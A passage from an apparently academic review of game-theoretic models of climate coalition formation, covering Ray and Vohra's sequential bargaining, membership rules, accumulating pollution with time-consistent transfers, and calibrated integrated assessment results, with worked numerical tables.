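The process still reaches it only if country 4 goes first, which happens with probability 0.19. On every other path, two vulnerable countries form a pair and no other country wants to join them. An exit cost keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to enter. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should choose the paths that start with country 4, because countries 1, 2 and 3 then get more and country 4 gets the same 4.5 as on its own, but this gives country 4 no positive reason to go first.

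The figure of 0.19 also depends on an arbitrary convention that sets every country's payoff to zero before the process begins. The model therefore counts a country's whole payoff as its gain from going first, even though a country gains nothing by forming a coalition of one, which emits the same as a country acting alone. If country 4 received an extra 10 regardless of emissions, none of its later choices would change, but its chance of going first would rise from 19% to 43%.

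The exit cost of 1.424 is also higher than necessary if members can rely on being paid. It is the difference between country 4's payoff outside the coalition, 4.5, and the 3.076 it gets inside before payments. Under the Markovian value, payments from the others would raise country 4's payoff to 4.5, so it would gain nothing by leaving. Each of the vulnerable countries would then gain about 0.395 by leaving, using the average value over the paths that reach the grand coalition, so an exit cost of that size would be enough. A division designed to prevent exits could reduce it further. The payoffs that the four countries could each get by leaving alone add up to 28.999, which is 1.186 more than the grand coalition has to divide, so an exit cost of about 0.30 per country would cover the difference.

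## Predicting several coalitions at once

The tests of a partial coalition so far have allowed only one treaty, with every non-member acting alone. If countries can form several treaties, a modeller has to predict the whole coalition structure.

### A worth for every structure

Predictions start from the partition function, which gives a coalition's worth for each way the other players could group themselves. In an example with four identical regions, a region on its own is worth 3.5 if the other three are also alone, 5.5 if two of them form a pair, and 9.5 if all three work together. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch (1996) mentions a 1963 study by Thrall and Lucas as an early exception to the habit of ignoring how other players' groupings affect a coalition's worth.

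A characteristic function, by contrast, gives each coalition a single worth "regardless of how outsiders are organized" (Montero 2023), so defining one requires a forecast of what outsiders will do, such as gamma or delta.

Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, keep the whole partition function and let the players predict which coalition structure will follow from each move. In one of their examples, three firms can form a cartel that earns 36 in suitable units, or 12 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left earns 16 and the others earn 8 each. But those two would earn 9 each by competing separately, so they split up. The firm that left then also earns 9, so it does better to stay in the cartel.

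In the second example, three players share a public good and get 1 each if they all cooperate. A player that leaves gets 2 if the other two stay together. They will stay together, because they get 0.25 each that way and nothing apart. A player therefore gains by leaving, so the grand coalition fails.

### The bargaining game

In their 2001 paper, Ray and Vohra apply this approach to the identical regions. Coalitions form one after another:

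1. One region proposes a coalition that includes itself.
2. The other regions it has named accept or refuse in turn.
3. If they all accept, the coalition forms and its membership is fixed for good.
4. If one refuses, that region makes the next proposal.
5. The remaining regions continue until each belongs to a coalition, possibly alone.

In the simple version of the game, members share their coalition's welfare equally, and a region that is indifferent between two proposals makes the larger one. Bloch's earlier game has the same sequence of moves and also fixes the division in advance. In Ray and Vohra's general version, a region can propose any division, but each refusal causes a delay. If the regions are patient enough, the same coalition structures form and members still share almost equally, since a region offered much less could refuse and make its own proposal.

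In the general version, regions must also base their decisions only on the current proposal and on which coalitions have already formed, so they cannot reward or punish each other for earlier offers. Without this restriction, the game can have many equilibria.

### Solving it backwards

A modeller starts with one region and adds one at a time. Two regions cooperate because each gets 2 together and 1.5 apart. With three, a region that stays out gets 4.5, because the other two will form a pair. It also gets 4.5 in the grand coalition, so it proposes the larger group. With four, as already shown, one region stays out and the other three form a coalition, so the structure is {1,3}.

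With five regions, the grand coalition forms again. If one region stayed out, the other four would split into a coalition of three and a single region, and the region that stayed out would get only 10.5. If two regions left together, the remaining three would cooperate, and the two that left would get 11 each. Both payoffs are below the 12.5 that each region gets in the grand coalition.

The table compares the grand coalition with the best alternative for the region that moves first.

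| Regions | Best alternative | First mover's payoff there | Payoff in grand coalition | Structure that forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.5 | {1} |
| 2 | {1,1} | 1.5 | 2 | {2} |
| 3 | {1,2} | 4.5 | 4.5 | {3} |
| 4 | {1,3} | 9.5 | 8 | {1,3} |
| 5 | {2,3} | 11 | 12.5 | {5} |
| 6 | {1,5} | 25.5 | 18 | {1,5} |
| 7 | {2,5} | 27 | 24.5 | {2,5} |
| 8 | {3,5} | 29.5 | 32 | {8} |

With seven regions, the first mover prefers forming a pair to acting alone. If it acted alone, the other six would split into a single region and a coalition of five, and it would get 26.5. If it takes a partner, the remaining five regions all cooperate.

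After eight, the grand coalition forms again with 13 regions and then with 20. For any other number, Ray and Vohra prove that a shortcut they call a decomposition gives the coalition sizes. The largest coalition's size is the largest number in the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, … that is smaller than the number of regions. The next coalition's size is the largest number in the list that fits into the remainder, and this step repeats until no regions are left. Twelve regions therefore split into coalitions of 8, 3 and 1. The rule works because regions that move first want the largest possible group to cooperate after them.

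The same calculation extends the list. Decompose n, using only numbers below n, into coalitions of sizes s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, with s₁ the smallest. The grand coalition forms if

n²/2 ≥ s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ² − s₁²/2.

For 20 regions, the decomposition is {2,5,13}. A member of the two-region coalition would get 196, less than the 200 it would get in the grand coalition, so 20 belongs in the list. The next three numbers in the list are 31, 48 and 74.

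### How much welfare is lost

Two coalitions of the same size never form, because their members would gain by merging. If each coalition had m members, each member would get 1.5m² from the two coalitions combined, but 2m² from a merged coalition of 2m members. This also rules out every region staying alone. So when the grand coalition fails, identical regions form coalitions of different sizes.

Ray and Vohra prove two further limits. With quadratic costs, total welfare is always more than a third of its maximum. The number of coalitions, k, also satisfies

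2ᵏ⁻¹ < n,

because each coalition, starting with the largest, contains more than half of the regions not yet counted. A hundred regions can form at most seven coalitions, and a thousand at most ten.

The results are better than these limits suggest. Among games with up to 20 regions, the worst result is with twelve, where coalitions of 1, 3 and 8 regions produce 618 out of a possible 864, or 72%. A hundred regions form only four coalitions, of 1, 5, 20 and 74 regions, and produce 77% of the maximum.

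The decomposition rule holds whenever the cost of abating z is proportional to a power of z greater than one, but the numbers in the list depend on the payoff functions. For example, if the cost is proportional to z^1.15 instead of z², four regions all cooperate.

Curved damages make the calculation harder because each coalition's emissions depend on which others have formed, but the modeller can still work backwards. In the example with five identical countries and curved damages, equal sharing leads to {1,1,3}, where each loner gets 0.207, compared with 0.083 in the grand coalition. This structure achieves 67% of the possible gain, although no coalition was internally stable in that example when everyone chose emissions at the same time.

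If countries differ, the order of proposals can change the result. Suppose agent 2 in Fan and Wang's example has already committed to acting alone. If agent 3 moves next, it also stays out, agents 1 and 4 form a pair, and total welfare is 31.513. If agent 4 moves next, it stays out, agents 1 and 3 form a pair, and total welfare is 30.442. *Sequential coalition formation and the core in the presence of externalities* (Kóczy, 2009) modifies Bloch's game and selects the equilibria that do not depend on the order of moves. These coincide with a version of the core in which a group that leaves is pessimistic about how the others will regroup.

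### Why ten regions get 80% instead of 12%

Ten regions form {2,8}, one coalition of two and one of eight. Each member of the smaller coalition gets 66 and each member of the larger gets 36, so total welfare is 420. That is 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 12% for the single coalition of three that survives free entry and exit.

Most of the difference comes from what a region expects to happen if it refuses to cooperate. Once the pair has formed, one of the other eight regions could act alone. The remaining seven would then split into coalitions of two and five, and the region would get 33.5 instead of 36, so it joins. Under the internal stability test, it would expect the other seven to stay together, which would leave it with 53.5, so it would leave the coalition.

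Allowing a second coalition matters much less. The farsighted countries in Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis's model can sustain a coalition of eight with two countries outside it, which achieves 76% of the possible gain. Having those two form their own coalition adds only four percentage points.

Membership must also be permanent, because a member of the eight would gain by leaving after the others had signed, when they could no longer regroup. Under Ray and Vohra's rules, each region can refuse before the coalition forms but cannot leave afterwards.

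### Open and exclusive membership

Several coalitions can also form when all countries choose at once. Eyckmans and Finus (2003), in *Coalition Formation in a Global Warming Game*, define three sets of rules for this:

- **Open membership:** each country announces a number, and those with the same number form a coalition. Nobody can keep a newcomer out.
- **Restricted open membership:** a country can also choose to stay alone, and then nobody can join it without its consent. Larger coalitions remain open.
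- **Exclusive membership:** each country lists the partners it wants, and countries with identical lists form a coalition.

A structure is stable if no country can gain by changing its own announcement. Under all three rules, the other members of a coalition stay together when one leaves. In the identical-regions example, this again limits every coalition to three members. For ten regions, the different rules give these results:

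| Rule | Stable structures | Total welfare | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coalition, free entry and exit | Three together, seven alone | 143 | 12% |
| Several coalitions, open membership | {2,2,2,2,2} or {2,2,3,3} | 180 or 225 | 21% or 32% |
| Several coalitions, restricted open or exclusive membership | Any with at most three regions in each coalition | 95 to 239 | 0% to 36% |
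| Coalitions formed in sequence, membership fixed | {2,8} | 420 | 80% |

The highest total payoff under exclusive membership, 239, comes from {1,3,3,3}. This structure is unstable under open membership because a member of a three-player coalition can raise its payoff from 23.5 to 24 by joining the lone player. The lone player would refuse if it could, because its payoff would fall from 27.5 to 24.

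Eyckmans and Finus explain that any structure stable under open membership is also stable under the two stricter rules, because those rules only remove ways to deviate. This fits Finus and Rundshagen's finding that agreements are easier to sustain when they require more consent. *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* gives a similar result for countries that may differ in any way.

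But the additional stable structures can be better or worse. Under exclusive membership, ten regions can all remain alone, because no region can form a coalition by itself. Under open membership this is not stable, since a region on its own would gain 0.5 by joining another. Exclusive membership therefore allows a better result but does not guarantee it. It also does not stop members from leaving, which is the main obstacle in this example.

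Under a stronger unanimity rule, a treaty takes effect only if every region it names signs, and otherwise those regions all act alone. The grand coalition of ten regions would then be stable, because a region that refused to join would see its payoff drop from 50 to 9.5. Bloch's game and Ray and Vohra's also require every member to consent, but after a refusal the remaining regions can form other coalitions. This weakens the deterrent to refusing, and ten regions do not all cooperate.

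Sang-Seung Yi compared open membership, unanimity and agreements that can only break up in *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997). *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, which analyzes firms that share research, finds that exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalition structures than open membership. The grand coalition is still rare under either rule, because firms outside a coalition benefit from its research.

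### Two regional agreements

A second treaty could bring in countries that would not join the first. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) studies this in a repeated game where countries must be willing to carry out punishments instead of renegotiating to avoid them. It finds that two regional agreements can keep more countries cooperating than one global treaty.

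Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, test the idea with Barrett's model of identical countries, in which each additional unit of abatement is worth less than the last. The first coalition chooses its abatement, then the second, then the outsiders. Both coalitions must be internally and externally stable, and countries must not gain by switching between them.

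With ten countries and expensive abatement, a single agreement has two members. If there are two agreements, one has three members and the other has two. The second agreement raises total abatement by 34% and total welfare by 26%. Countries then achieve 27% of the possible gain from full cooperation, up from 7%.

Adding a third member to the first agreement would by itself produce about 70% of this increase in welfare. Without a second agreement, a member of the trio would get 35.52 by staying and 35.58 by leaving, so the trio is not quite stable. With a second agreement, staying becomes slightly better than leaving. The large effect therefore depends on parameters that put the first agreement very close to attracting a third member.

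A second agreement can also reduce welfare. When abatement is cheap relative to its benefits, a single agreement includes five of the ten players. Adding a second agreement with two members reduces total welfare from 7,279 to 7,276, because the second group chooses after the first and abates less than its members would as outsiders.

With 100 countries and expensive abatement, the second agreement raises abatement and welfare by only about 1%. A column on VoxEU explains that when there are many countries and a small group forms a treaty, most countries remain outside it, and only a small group of those will form the next one. With few countries, the two groups can include most of them. The column therefore suggests negotiating among the twenty or so largest emitters, because emissions would still fall even if the talks split into competing treaties.

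The identical-regions example supports this caution. It shows that small treaties achieve little when there are many players, even if almost every player belongs to one. With ten regions, each trio adds 48 to total welfare, so two trios achieve 24% of the possible gain. With 100 regions, 33 trios would include all but one region but achieve only 4% of the possible gain.

### Agreements that can only break up

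*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) uses the model mentioned earlier, in which a coalition can split but its members can never regroup with outsiders. All players start in one coalition, and a group that considers leaving must predict whether it will split further and whether the players it leaves behind will split too.

With four identical regions, this again gives {1,3}. If one region leaves, each of the other three would get 5.5 whether it stayed or left, so none of them gains by leaving.

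Ray and Vohra also apply the idea to a public-goods economy. Full cooperation occurs only at certain numbers of players, and these numbers become sparse as they get larger. At other numbers, one coalition produces the good and everyone else free-rides. They also calculate results for Cournot markets with up to nine firms. Every equilibrium is inefficient with five to eight firms, but an efficient one exists again with nine.

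The pattern has the same cause as the gaps in the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The grand coalition fails when a group would gain by leaving because the smaller structure that results is stable enough. If every such structure would break down further, the leavers would lose, so everyone stays. Adding one player can therefore destroy full cooperation or restore it.

Starting with everyone together is a strong assumption, however. Countries that begin apart could never cooperate, because these rules don't let them merge. The later bargaining game avoids this problem by letting players who have not yet signed anything form coalitions.

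### Whether coalitions stay fixed

In the bargaining game, a coalition still cannot expand after it has formed, and Chander objects that coalitions could merge. In {2,8}, a merger would raise total welfare from 420 to 500. If the regions shared the extra 80 equally, each member of the pair would get 74 and each member of the eight would get 44.

If the eight expected this merger, though, they would not form a coalition in the first place. With equal sharing of the gain, each of the ten regions would finish with

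50 + (average abatement cost before the merger − its own abatement cost before the merger).

A region acting alone has the lowest possible cost, so it would always finish with at least 50, and none of the eight would accept 44. All ten would stay alone until the merger and then receive 50 each. If waiting were costly, they would form the grand coalition immediately.

Ray and Vohra (2001) argue that the structure they predict would still form first and would determine how the regions later divided the gain. The calculation above shows that this does not follow if everyone foresees a costless merger with equal sharing. Their structure makes sense as a first stage only if the regions do not expect a merger, if merging would be costly, or if they would divide the gain in some other way.

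Ray and Vohra (1999) acknowledge that they avoided renegotiation partly because it is hard to model. A player that leaves gains bargaining power because the others want it back, but it may give up that power by returning. Another player could then leave and make the same demand. A full model would have to track these departures and returns, along with what each player earns during them.

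## Extending the model to pollution that accumulates

Carbon dioxide emitted today will still cause damage decades from now. A coalition dealing with such a pollutant has to plan over many periods, and a member that was willing to join may later want to leave. To treat the coalition as one agent, a modeller has to assume that the coalition's objective stays the same throughout.

### The stock and the coalition's payoff

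Total pollution in period t is what remains from the period before, plus new emissions:

Eₜ = (1 − δ)Eₜ₋₁ + Σ eᵢₜ.

Here δ is the share of the stock that decays each period, and the sum runs over all countries. *Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control* (Germain, Toint and colleagues, 2003) uses this equation. In its climate example, δ is 8.33% per decade, so half of any addition to the stock remains after about 80 years.

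A coalition that acts as one agent maximises

Σₜ βᵗ [Σ uᵢ(eᵢₜ) − Σ dᵢ(Eₜ)],

where the inner sums run over its members and β is the discount factor.

When damages are linear, accumulation does not change which coalitions are worth joining, because it multiplies every payoff by the same factor. A unit emitted now does harm in every later period, and its discounted total harm is 1/(1 − β(1 − δ)) times the harm it does in the first period. If β(1 − δ) = 0.9, this multiple is 10. Each member of a coalition of s identical regions then abates 10s instead of s, and every payoff per period is 100 times as large.

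A plan that maximises the coalition's total payoff at the start also maximises the remaining total at any later date, as long as the members' weights and shared discount factor stay the same. Suppose instead one member has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If they have equal weights today, their plan gives the patient member's payoff three periods ahead nearly six times the weight of the other's (0.729 against 0.125). When that period arrives, the coalition will weight the two payoffs equally and want to change its plan. Such shifts don't always hurt cooperation. Harstad and Kessler find that more governments sign a treaty when their preferences are inconsistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarised.

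### Solving the game between coalitions

If damages are curved, the modeller works backwards from the last period. In that period, the coalitions play the static game with the pollution they inherit, so each coalition's payoff is a function V of that stock. In the period before, each coalition maximises its current payoff plus βV(Eₜ), taking the others' current emissions as given. If there is no last period, the modeller looks for a function V that stays the same from one period to the next. This V is linear when damages are linear, and quadratic when revenue and damage are quadratic.

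Suppose the five identical countries with curved damages act alone for two periods, with no decay and no discounting. In the second period, each emits 0.5 − 0.1E₁. One more unit left over from the first period makes the other four cut their emissions by a total of 0.4, so a country counts only 60% of the later harm it would count if the others did not respond. The five emit 1.52 in the first period, compared with 1.00 if they had fixed their emissions for both periods in advance and 0.12 if they had formed a grand coalition. Germain and colleagues explain that emissions are generally higher when countries can respond to the stock. A country that emits today moves before those that emit tomorrow, which gives it the same kind of advantage as a coalition that moves first.

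Fan and Wang's Lemma 1 covers only the revenue and damage of a single period, but V also includes payments that members expect to make or receive later, so the lemma does not establish that a coalition's problem is well behaved here. Germain and colleagues warn that these payments can make a country's objective badly behaved even when all the underlying cost functions are convex. They checked their own example numerically and found no such problem.

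### Divisions that survive renegotiation

Suppose a two-period agreement gives country 1 a gain of 5 in the first period and a loss of 2 in the second, compared with no agreement, while country 2 loses 1 and then gains 4. Each gains 3 overall, so both sign. But in the second period, country 1 would do better to leave. The countries can prevent this if country 1 pays 3 to country 2 in the first period and gets it back in the second. Each country then gains 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. If they renegotiated between periods and split the remaining gain of 2 equally, each would still get 1.

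A division with this property is time-consistent. Petrosjan and Zaccour (2003), in *Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction*, apply the idea to the Shapley value, which gives every order of joining equal weight. Write φᵢ for country i's Shapley value in the game that starts from the current stock. Iljina and Kozlovskaya, in *D.W.K. Yeung's Condition for the Coalitional Solution of the Game of Pollution*, state the payment rule for a model in continuous time with discount rate ρ. At each moment, country i should receive

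ρφᵢ − dφᵢ/dt.

The first term is the interest on its remaining share, and the second pays out any fall in that share. At every date, the remaining share equals its Shapley value in the game from that date on.

Countries A, B and C from the voting example illustrate the rule if a unit of emissions eventually causes them discounted damage of 3, 4 and 7, respectively. In each period, the coalition of A and B is worth 98, A and C 140, B and C 154, and all three 294.

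| Payoff per period | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act alone | 37.5 | 48 | 73.5 |
| Shapley value | 78.6 | 90.8 | 124.6 |
| Chander–Tulkens rule | 66.4 | 86.6 | 141 |
| w-value | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Leaving while the other two stay together | 70.5 | 88 | 122.5 |

Only the Shapley value, of the three divisions, gives every country at least what it would get by leaving the other two as a pair. Under this division, each country bears its own damage as the stock changes, and C pays a constant 71.4 per period, of which A receives 50.6 and B 20.8. With curved damages, the payments would vary with the stock.

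Petrosjan and Zaccour calculate what a group is worth by holding outsiders to the emissions they would choose if everyone acted alone. Kozlovskaia, in *Coalitional Solution in a Game Theoretic Model of Territorial Environmental Production*, defends this method as less work, because the modeller solves one equilibrium instead of one for almost every possible group. The method doesn't change a group's worth when damages are linear. When damages are curved, it ignores leakage, so it would overstate what a pair in the five-country example could earn. Kozlovskaia adds that, under this method, two groups may be worth less together than apart unless the parameters meet certain conditions.

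Payments under the Shapley value depend on what each possible group of countries could earn, so every group, not just the grand coalition, must be able to act as one agent from any date onwards. Time consistency guarantees only that the rule will give the same answer later, so a country that disliked the rule at the start will still dislike it.

A member's share also depends on how much pollution harms its partners. *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs* (Benchekroun and Taherkhani, 2014) shows that when one country reduces its own damage, the others can end up worse off under this division. If adaptation cut C's loss per unit from 7 to 4, A's share would fall from 78.6 to 54.3 and B's from 90.8 to 63.6, because C would have less reason to abate or to pay for abatement.

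### Core transfers in every period

Germain and colleagues instead apply the Chander–Tulkens rule afresh in each period, so that no group wants to leave at any date. They start from the last period, where the rule works as it does in the static game. In the period before, every country knows that cooperation will be worthwhile in the next period, whatever happens now. Each country therefore expects that if talks fail, countries will act alone for one period and then cooperate again.

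The formula is the same as in the static game, with two changes. The revenue a country gives up is now its loss compared with this fallback, and its share of everyone's costs now depends on both current damage and the higher costs that one more unit of stock brings the country in later periods.

The resulting division is in the gamma-core of each period's game if damages are linear. If damages are curved, the theorem needs two further conditions. Each country's later costs, after transfers, must rise with the stock at a constant or increasing rate, and the members of any group that leaves must bear at least as much total abatement cost as they would in the fallback. Germain and colleagues think exceptions to the second condition are unlikely because a group that leaves always emits less than its members would in the fallback. Lower emissions don't quite guarantee the condition, since a group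 can emit less and still have lower abatement costs if it divides its emissions better among its members.

Their numerical example has three regions: the industrialised countries, China and the rest of the world. Under the efficient plan, China cuts its emissions by 30% in the first decade, compared with 14% for the industrialised countries, because abatement is cheaper in China. The figures below compare each region's position with the fallback, in billions of 1990 US dollars.

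| First decade | Gain before transfer | Transfer | Gain after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 41.6 | −10.3 | 31.3 |
| China | −12.8 | +17.2 | 4.5 |
| Rest of the world | 51.7 | −6.9 | 44.7 |

In every decade, China would lose from cooperation without payments but gains with them. Even without payments, no pair of regions would want to leave, although Germain and colleagues note that this result does not hold in similar models. The rest of the world would receive 44 in total if the regions negotiated only once, for the whole time span, but it pays 20 when they negotiate in every period.

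This scheme relies less on the single-agent assumption than the Shapley value does, because a group that leaves has to act as one agent for only one period. But it requires everyone to believe that the group will rejoin in the next period, which rules out lasting commitments like those in Ray and Vohra's model.

### Coalitions that compete and share

If several coalitions coexist, each needs a policy towards the others and a way to divide its own payoff. Kozlovskaya, Petrosyan and Zenkevich developed a two-level scheme in 2010. On the first level, the coalitions choose their emissions in a coalitional equilibrium. On the second, each coalition's members divide its payoff by the Shapley value, which they calculate from what smaller groups inside the coalition could earn while the other coalitions keep to their equilibrium emissions. The older Owen value is based on the assumption that the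 coalitions would go on to cooperate with one another.

If A and B form a coalition against C, all three countries abate 7, so the pair earns 98 and C earns 122.5. The pair earns 12.5 more than A and B would by acting alone. They split this gain equally, so A receives 43.75 and B receives 54.25.

Iljina and Kozlovskaya show how to distribute these shares over time. They add a condition, which they name after the game theorist D.W.K. Yeung, that if the agreement collapses at any date, no member should be worse off than if everyone had acted alone from the start. With identical countries and linear damages, every partition meets this condition, because no country ever gets less in a period than it would if all acted alone. A pair that loses from leakage, like the one in the five-country example, would violate it from the start.

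Kozlovskaia applies the scheme to seven firms that sell the same product. Their pollution settles at 13,828 if they all compete, 7,415 if they all cooperate, and between 9,653 and 11,803 in five cases of partial cooperation. Full cooperation also raises the price from 1,086 to 4,292. The merged firm restricts output both to earn more and to limit damage, so only part of the reduction in pollution comes from the aim of limiting damage.

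Both levels take the partition as given, so they show what the members of each coalition would receive, but not whether anyone would prefer a different one.

### A country that pollution does not harm

Su (2023), in *Game-theoretic methods for stability analysis in environmental pollution control problems*, analyzes the stability of coalitions among three countries when pollution accumulates. Country 1 suffers no damage from the pollution stock, while countries 2 and 3 suffer damage that rises with the square of the stock. A partition of the countries into coalitions is Nash stable if no country would gain by moving to another coalition or acting alone. It is individually stable if a country could gain only by joining a coalition that would reject it. The difference resembles the one between open and exclusive membership.

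Each cell gives the payoffs of countries 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Partition | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 4.167, 2.772, 6.306 | 4.167, 2.056, 2.029 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 4.167, 2.810, 6.581 | 4.167, 2.048, 2.813 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 4.069, 2.976, 6.596 | 3.965, 2.470, 2.736 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 3.995, 3.043, 6.67 | 3.724, 2.672, 2.99 |
| {1,2,3} | 3.734, 3.205, 7.085 | 3.279, 2.859, 3.898 |

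(Su prints 1.994 and 1.180 for country 3 in the fourth row, but the model's equations give 6.67 and 2.99. The verdicts are the same either way.)

No partition is Nash stable in either run. Country 1 leaves any coalition, and when it is alone, at least one of the others wants to join it because country 1 would then cut its emissions. Country 1 would refuse, so the only individually stable partition is {1}, {2,3} in the first run and {1}, {2}, {3} in the second.

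The second result depends on the 0.008 that country 2 would lose by joining country 3. Country 3 would gain 0.784, so a tiny payment to country 2 would make joining worthwhile for both. With payments, even the grand coalition can hold, because its total exceeds the sum of what each country could get by leaving alone. The total is 14.024 against 13.806 in the first run, and 10.036 against 9.575 in the second.

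The payoffs imply a discount rate of 3, so a payoff one unit of time ahead is worth only 5% as much as an immediate one. The runs therefore illustrate the method better than they show what would happen with a long-lived pollutant. They also test each partition only from the start of the game, and a partition that holds then may not hold once the stock has grown.

In Su's other model, a country that suffers from pollution signs a contract with one that does not, instead of merging with it into a single player. The first country gives the second a share of its gross revenue, the second takes on a share of the first's damage, and each then chooses its own emissions. With shares of 40% of revenue and 97% of damage, their payoffs rise by 40% and 46%, respectively. These increases are about 99% of what they could gain by acting as one agent. The contract must still bind both countries to the payments,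 but neither has to follow a joint emissions plan.

*Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025) adds seasons to a three-player game. Pollution decays at one rate for part of the year and at another for the rest, which makes the game "hybrid". Two players are farsighted, one is myopic, and damages are linear. In every partition, the stock settles into a yearly cycle. On its own, the myopic player emits as much as it can, but in a coalition it follows the same seasonal pattern as its partners. The stock is lowest under the grand coalition.

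Wu and colleagues can treat a coalition of different kinds of players as one agent only because of how they define myopia. Their myopic player ignores pollution but has the same discount rate as the others, so the coalition can still add up everyone's payoffs. If one player discounted the future more heavily than the others, the coalition's objective would change over time. Wu and colleagues also derive a condition under which their division is time-consistent, with payments that change with the seasons. They note that earlier work on similar coalitions did not address time consistency.

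### When membership can be revised

In a 2007 model by Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph, countries decide in each period whether to belong to a treaty, and damage per unit of emissions rises with the stock of pollution. If the stock starts low, membership falls as pollution builds up. Aart de Zeeuw found in 2008 that farsighted countries can sustain large coalitions in a simple repeated game, but when the stock changes over time, they can do so only if damage is small relative to the cost of abatement. In both models the coalition sets emissions as one agent, while each country decides for itself whether to belong.

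Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, are more hopeful. In their model, countries emit and invest in green technology, but a treaty can set only emissions. This incomplete contract creates a hold-up problem. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it for larger cuts in the next round of talks. Countries expect this and invest too little when talks are near. A long treaty avoids the problem for most of its life.

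The coalition also chooses how long its treaty will last. If an expected member stays out, the others can sign a long treaty without it, or a one-period treaty in the hope that it will join the next one. Everyone invests less under a short treaty, which also hurts the country that stayed out, so that country may prefer to join at once.

Harstad gives two limits on the size m of the coalition. Let r be how steeply the cost of investment rises, relative to how steeply the loss from using less energy rises. The remaining members will choose a short treaty if

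m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((r + β)/(r + 1))),

and the missing country will prefer to join if

m ≤ 3 + 2β/(r − β),

a limit that applies only when r is greater than β. With β = 0.9, the largest possible coalition has 22 members when r = 0.1, 30 when r = 0.5, 21 when r = 1 and only four when r = 2. If investment is cheap, a short treaty costs the remaining members too much. If it is expensive, investment matters so little that the threat does not deter anyone.

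The result depends on the coalition acting as one agent when it chooses emissions and the length of the treaty, while each member chooses its own investment. If the members could also agree on investment, the limit on coalition size would return to three.

Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) find that the threat also disappears if countries can quickly install a cheap technology, because they do not underinvest in it. Large coalitions then fail. Another reason to sign shorter treaties is that nobody knows what the right targets will be several decades from now. Harstad suggests leaving the old targets in force until countries agree on new ones. A country that had invested would then be comfortable if talks failed, and would bargain from a stronger position.

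In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), countries sign one permanent agreement but can put it off and negotiate again in the next period. The model relies on neither investment nor short treaties. Take the earlier example, in which each of ten countries can abate one unit at a cost of 2.5, and each unit is worth 1 to every country. The static test allows only three members. Suppose all ten are expected to sign and one refuses. The other nine could sign without it and get 6.5 each per period, or wait one period and then get 7.5 each per period once all ten sign. They will wait if β is above about 0.87. Refusing would then only delay the agreement, so the tenth country signs at once.

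Like Chander's defence of the gamma forecast, this works only if refusals are temporary. The coalition must also decide as one agent whether to sign or wait. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that such models are sensitive to small details, such as whether countries can sign short-term treaties and how they negotiate them. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive, which could help explain why the Paris talks succeeded after the Copenhagen talks failed.

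## Comparing the predictions with calibrated models and experiments

The examples so far use invented numbers. Economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of economic growth with a simple climate model, to study which climate coalitions might be stable among real regions. They calibrate these models by choosing parameters so that the models match data on output, population and emissions, and published estimates of the costs of abatement and warming.

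### How a climate model gives a coalition its worth

*Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements for the Climate Change Problem* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 1999) adapts RICE, a model by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang. The model has six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. In each period, a region divides its output among consumption, investment and abatement. Unabated emissions build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature, which reduces every region's output. A region's payoff is its total consumption over time, discounted at 1.5% a year.

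To find a coalition's worth, Eyckmans and Tulkens use a routine like this:

1. Start with a trial plan of investment and abatement for every region.
2. Find the plan that gives the coalition's members the highest total payoff, holding the outsiders' plans fixed.
3. Let each outsider in turn choose its own best plan, holding all other plans fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans hardly change, then add up the members' payoffs.

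This gives a coalitional equilibrium in which every player commits to a whole plan at the start. Step 2 treats the coalition as one player, so no result from such a model can confirm or refute the single-agent assumption.

A modeller can solve for every coalition of six regions because there are only 63, counting each region alone and the grand coalition, whereas eighteen regions can form 262,143.

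### The core test with six regions

In the 1999 simulation, discounted world consumption is 1.75% higher when each region acts alone than when nobody abates. Full cooperation adds another 0.73%, so the regions get about 70% of the total gain without a treaty. Compared with each region acting alone, full cooperation without payments would cost China $934 billion, the former Soviet Union $340 billion and the United States $14 billion, in 1990 dollars.

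Eyckmans and Tulkens then added payments based on the Chander–Tulkens rule and checked every coalition. None could do better by leaving, so the division was in the gamma-core. The theorem behind the rule didn't guarantee this, because it covers linear damages and the damages in RICE are nonlinear. The published version, *Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem*, introduced a descendant of RICE called the ClimNeg World Simulation (CWS) model.

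Until 2100, however, cooperation costs the world more than it saves. The regions that gain in the long run would have to pay the others before their own gains arrived, and they can't borrow against benefits a century away.

Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010) repeated the test with an updated CWS in *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*. The table gives their results in billions of 1990 dollars, relative to what each region gets when all act alone.

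| Region | Payoff acting alone | Gain before payments | Payment received | Gain after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 148,266 | 680 | −312 | 368 |
| Japan | 30,645 | 110 | −42 | 68 |
| European Union | 108,413 | 473 | −209 | 265 |
| China | 36,156 | −92 | 196 | 104 |
| Former Soviet Union | 9,745 | 44 | −23 | 21 |
| Rest of the world | 52,326 | −219 | 389 | 170 |

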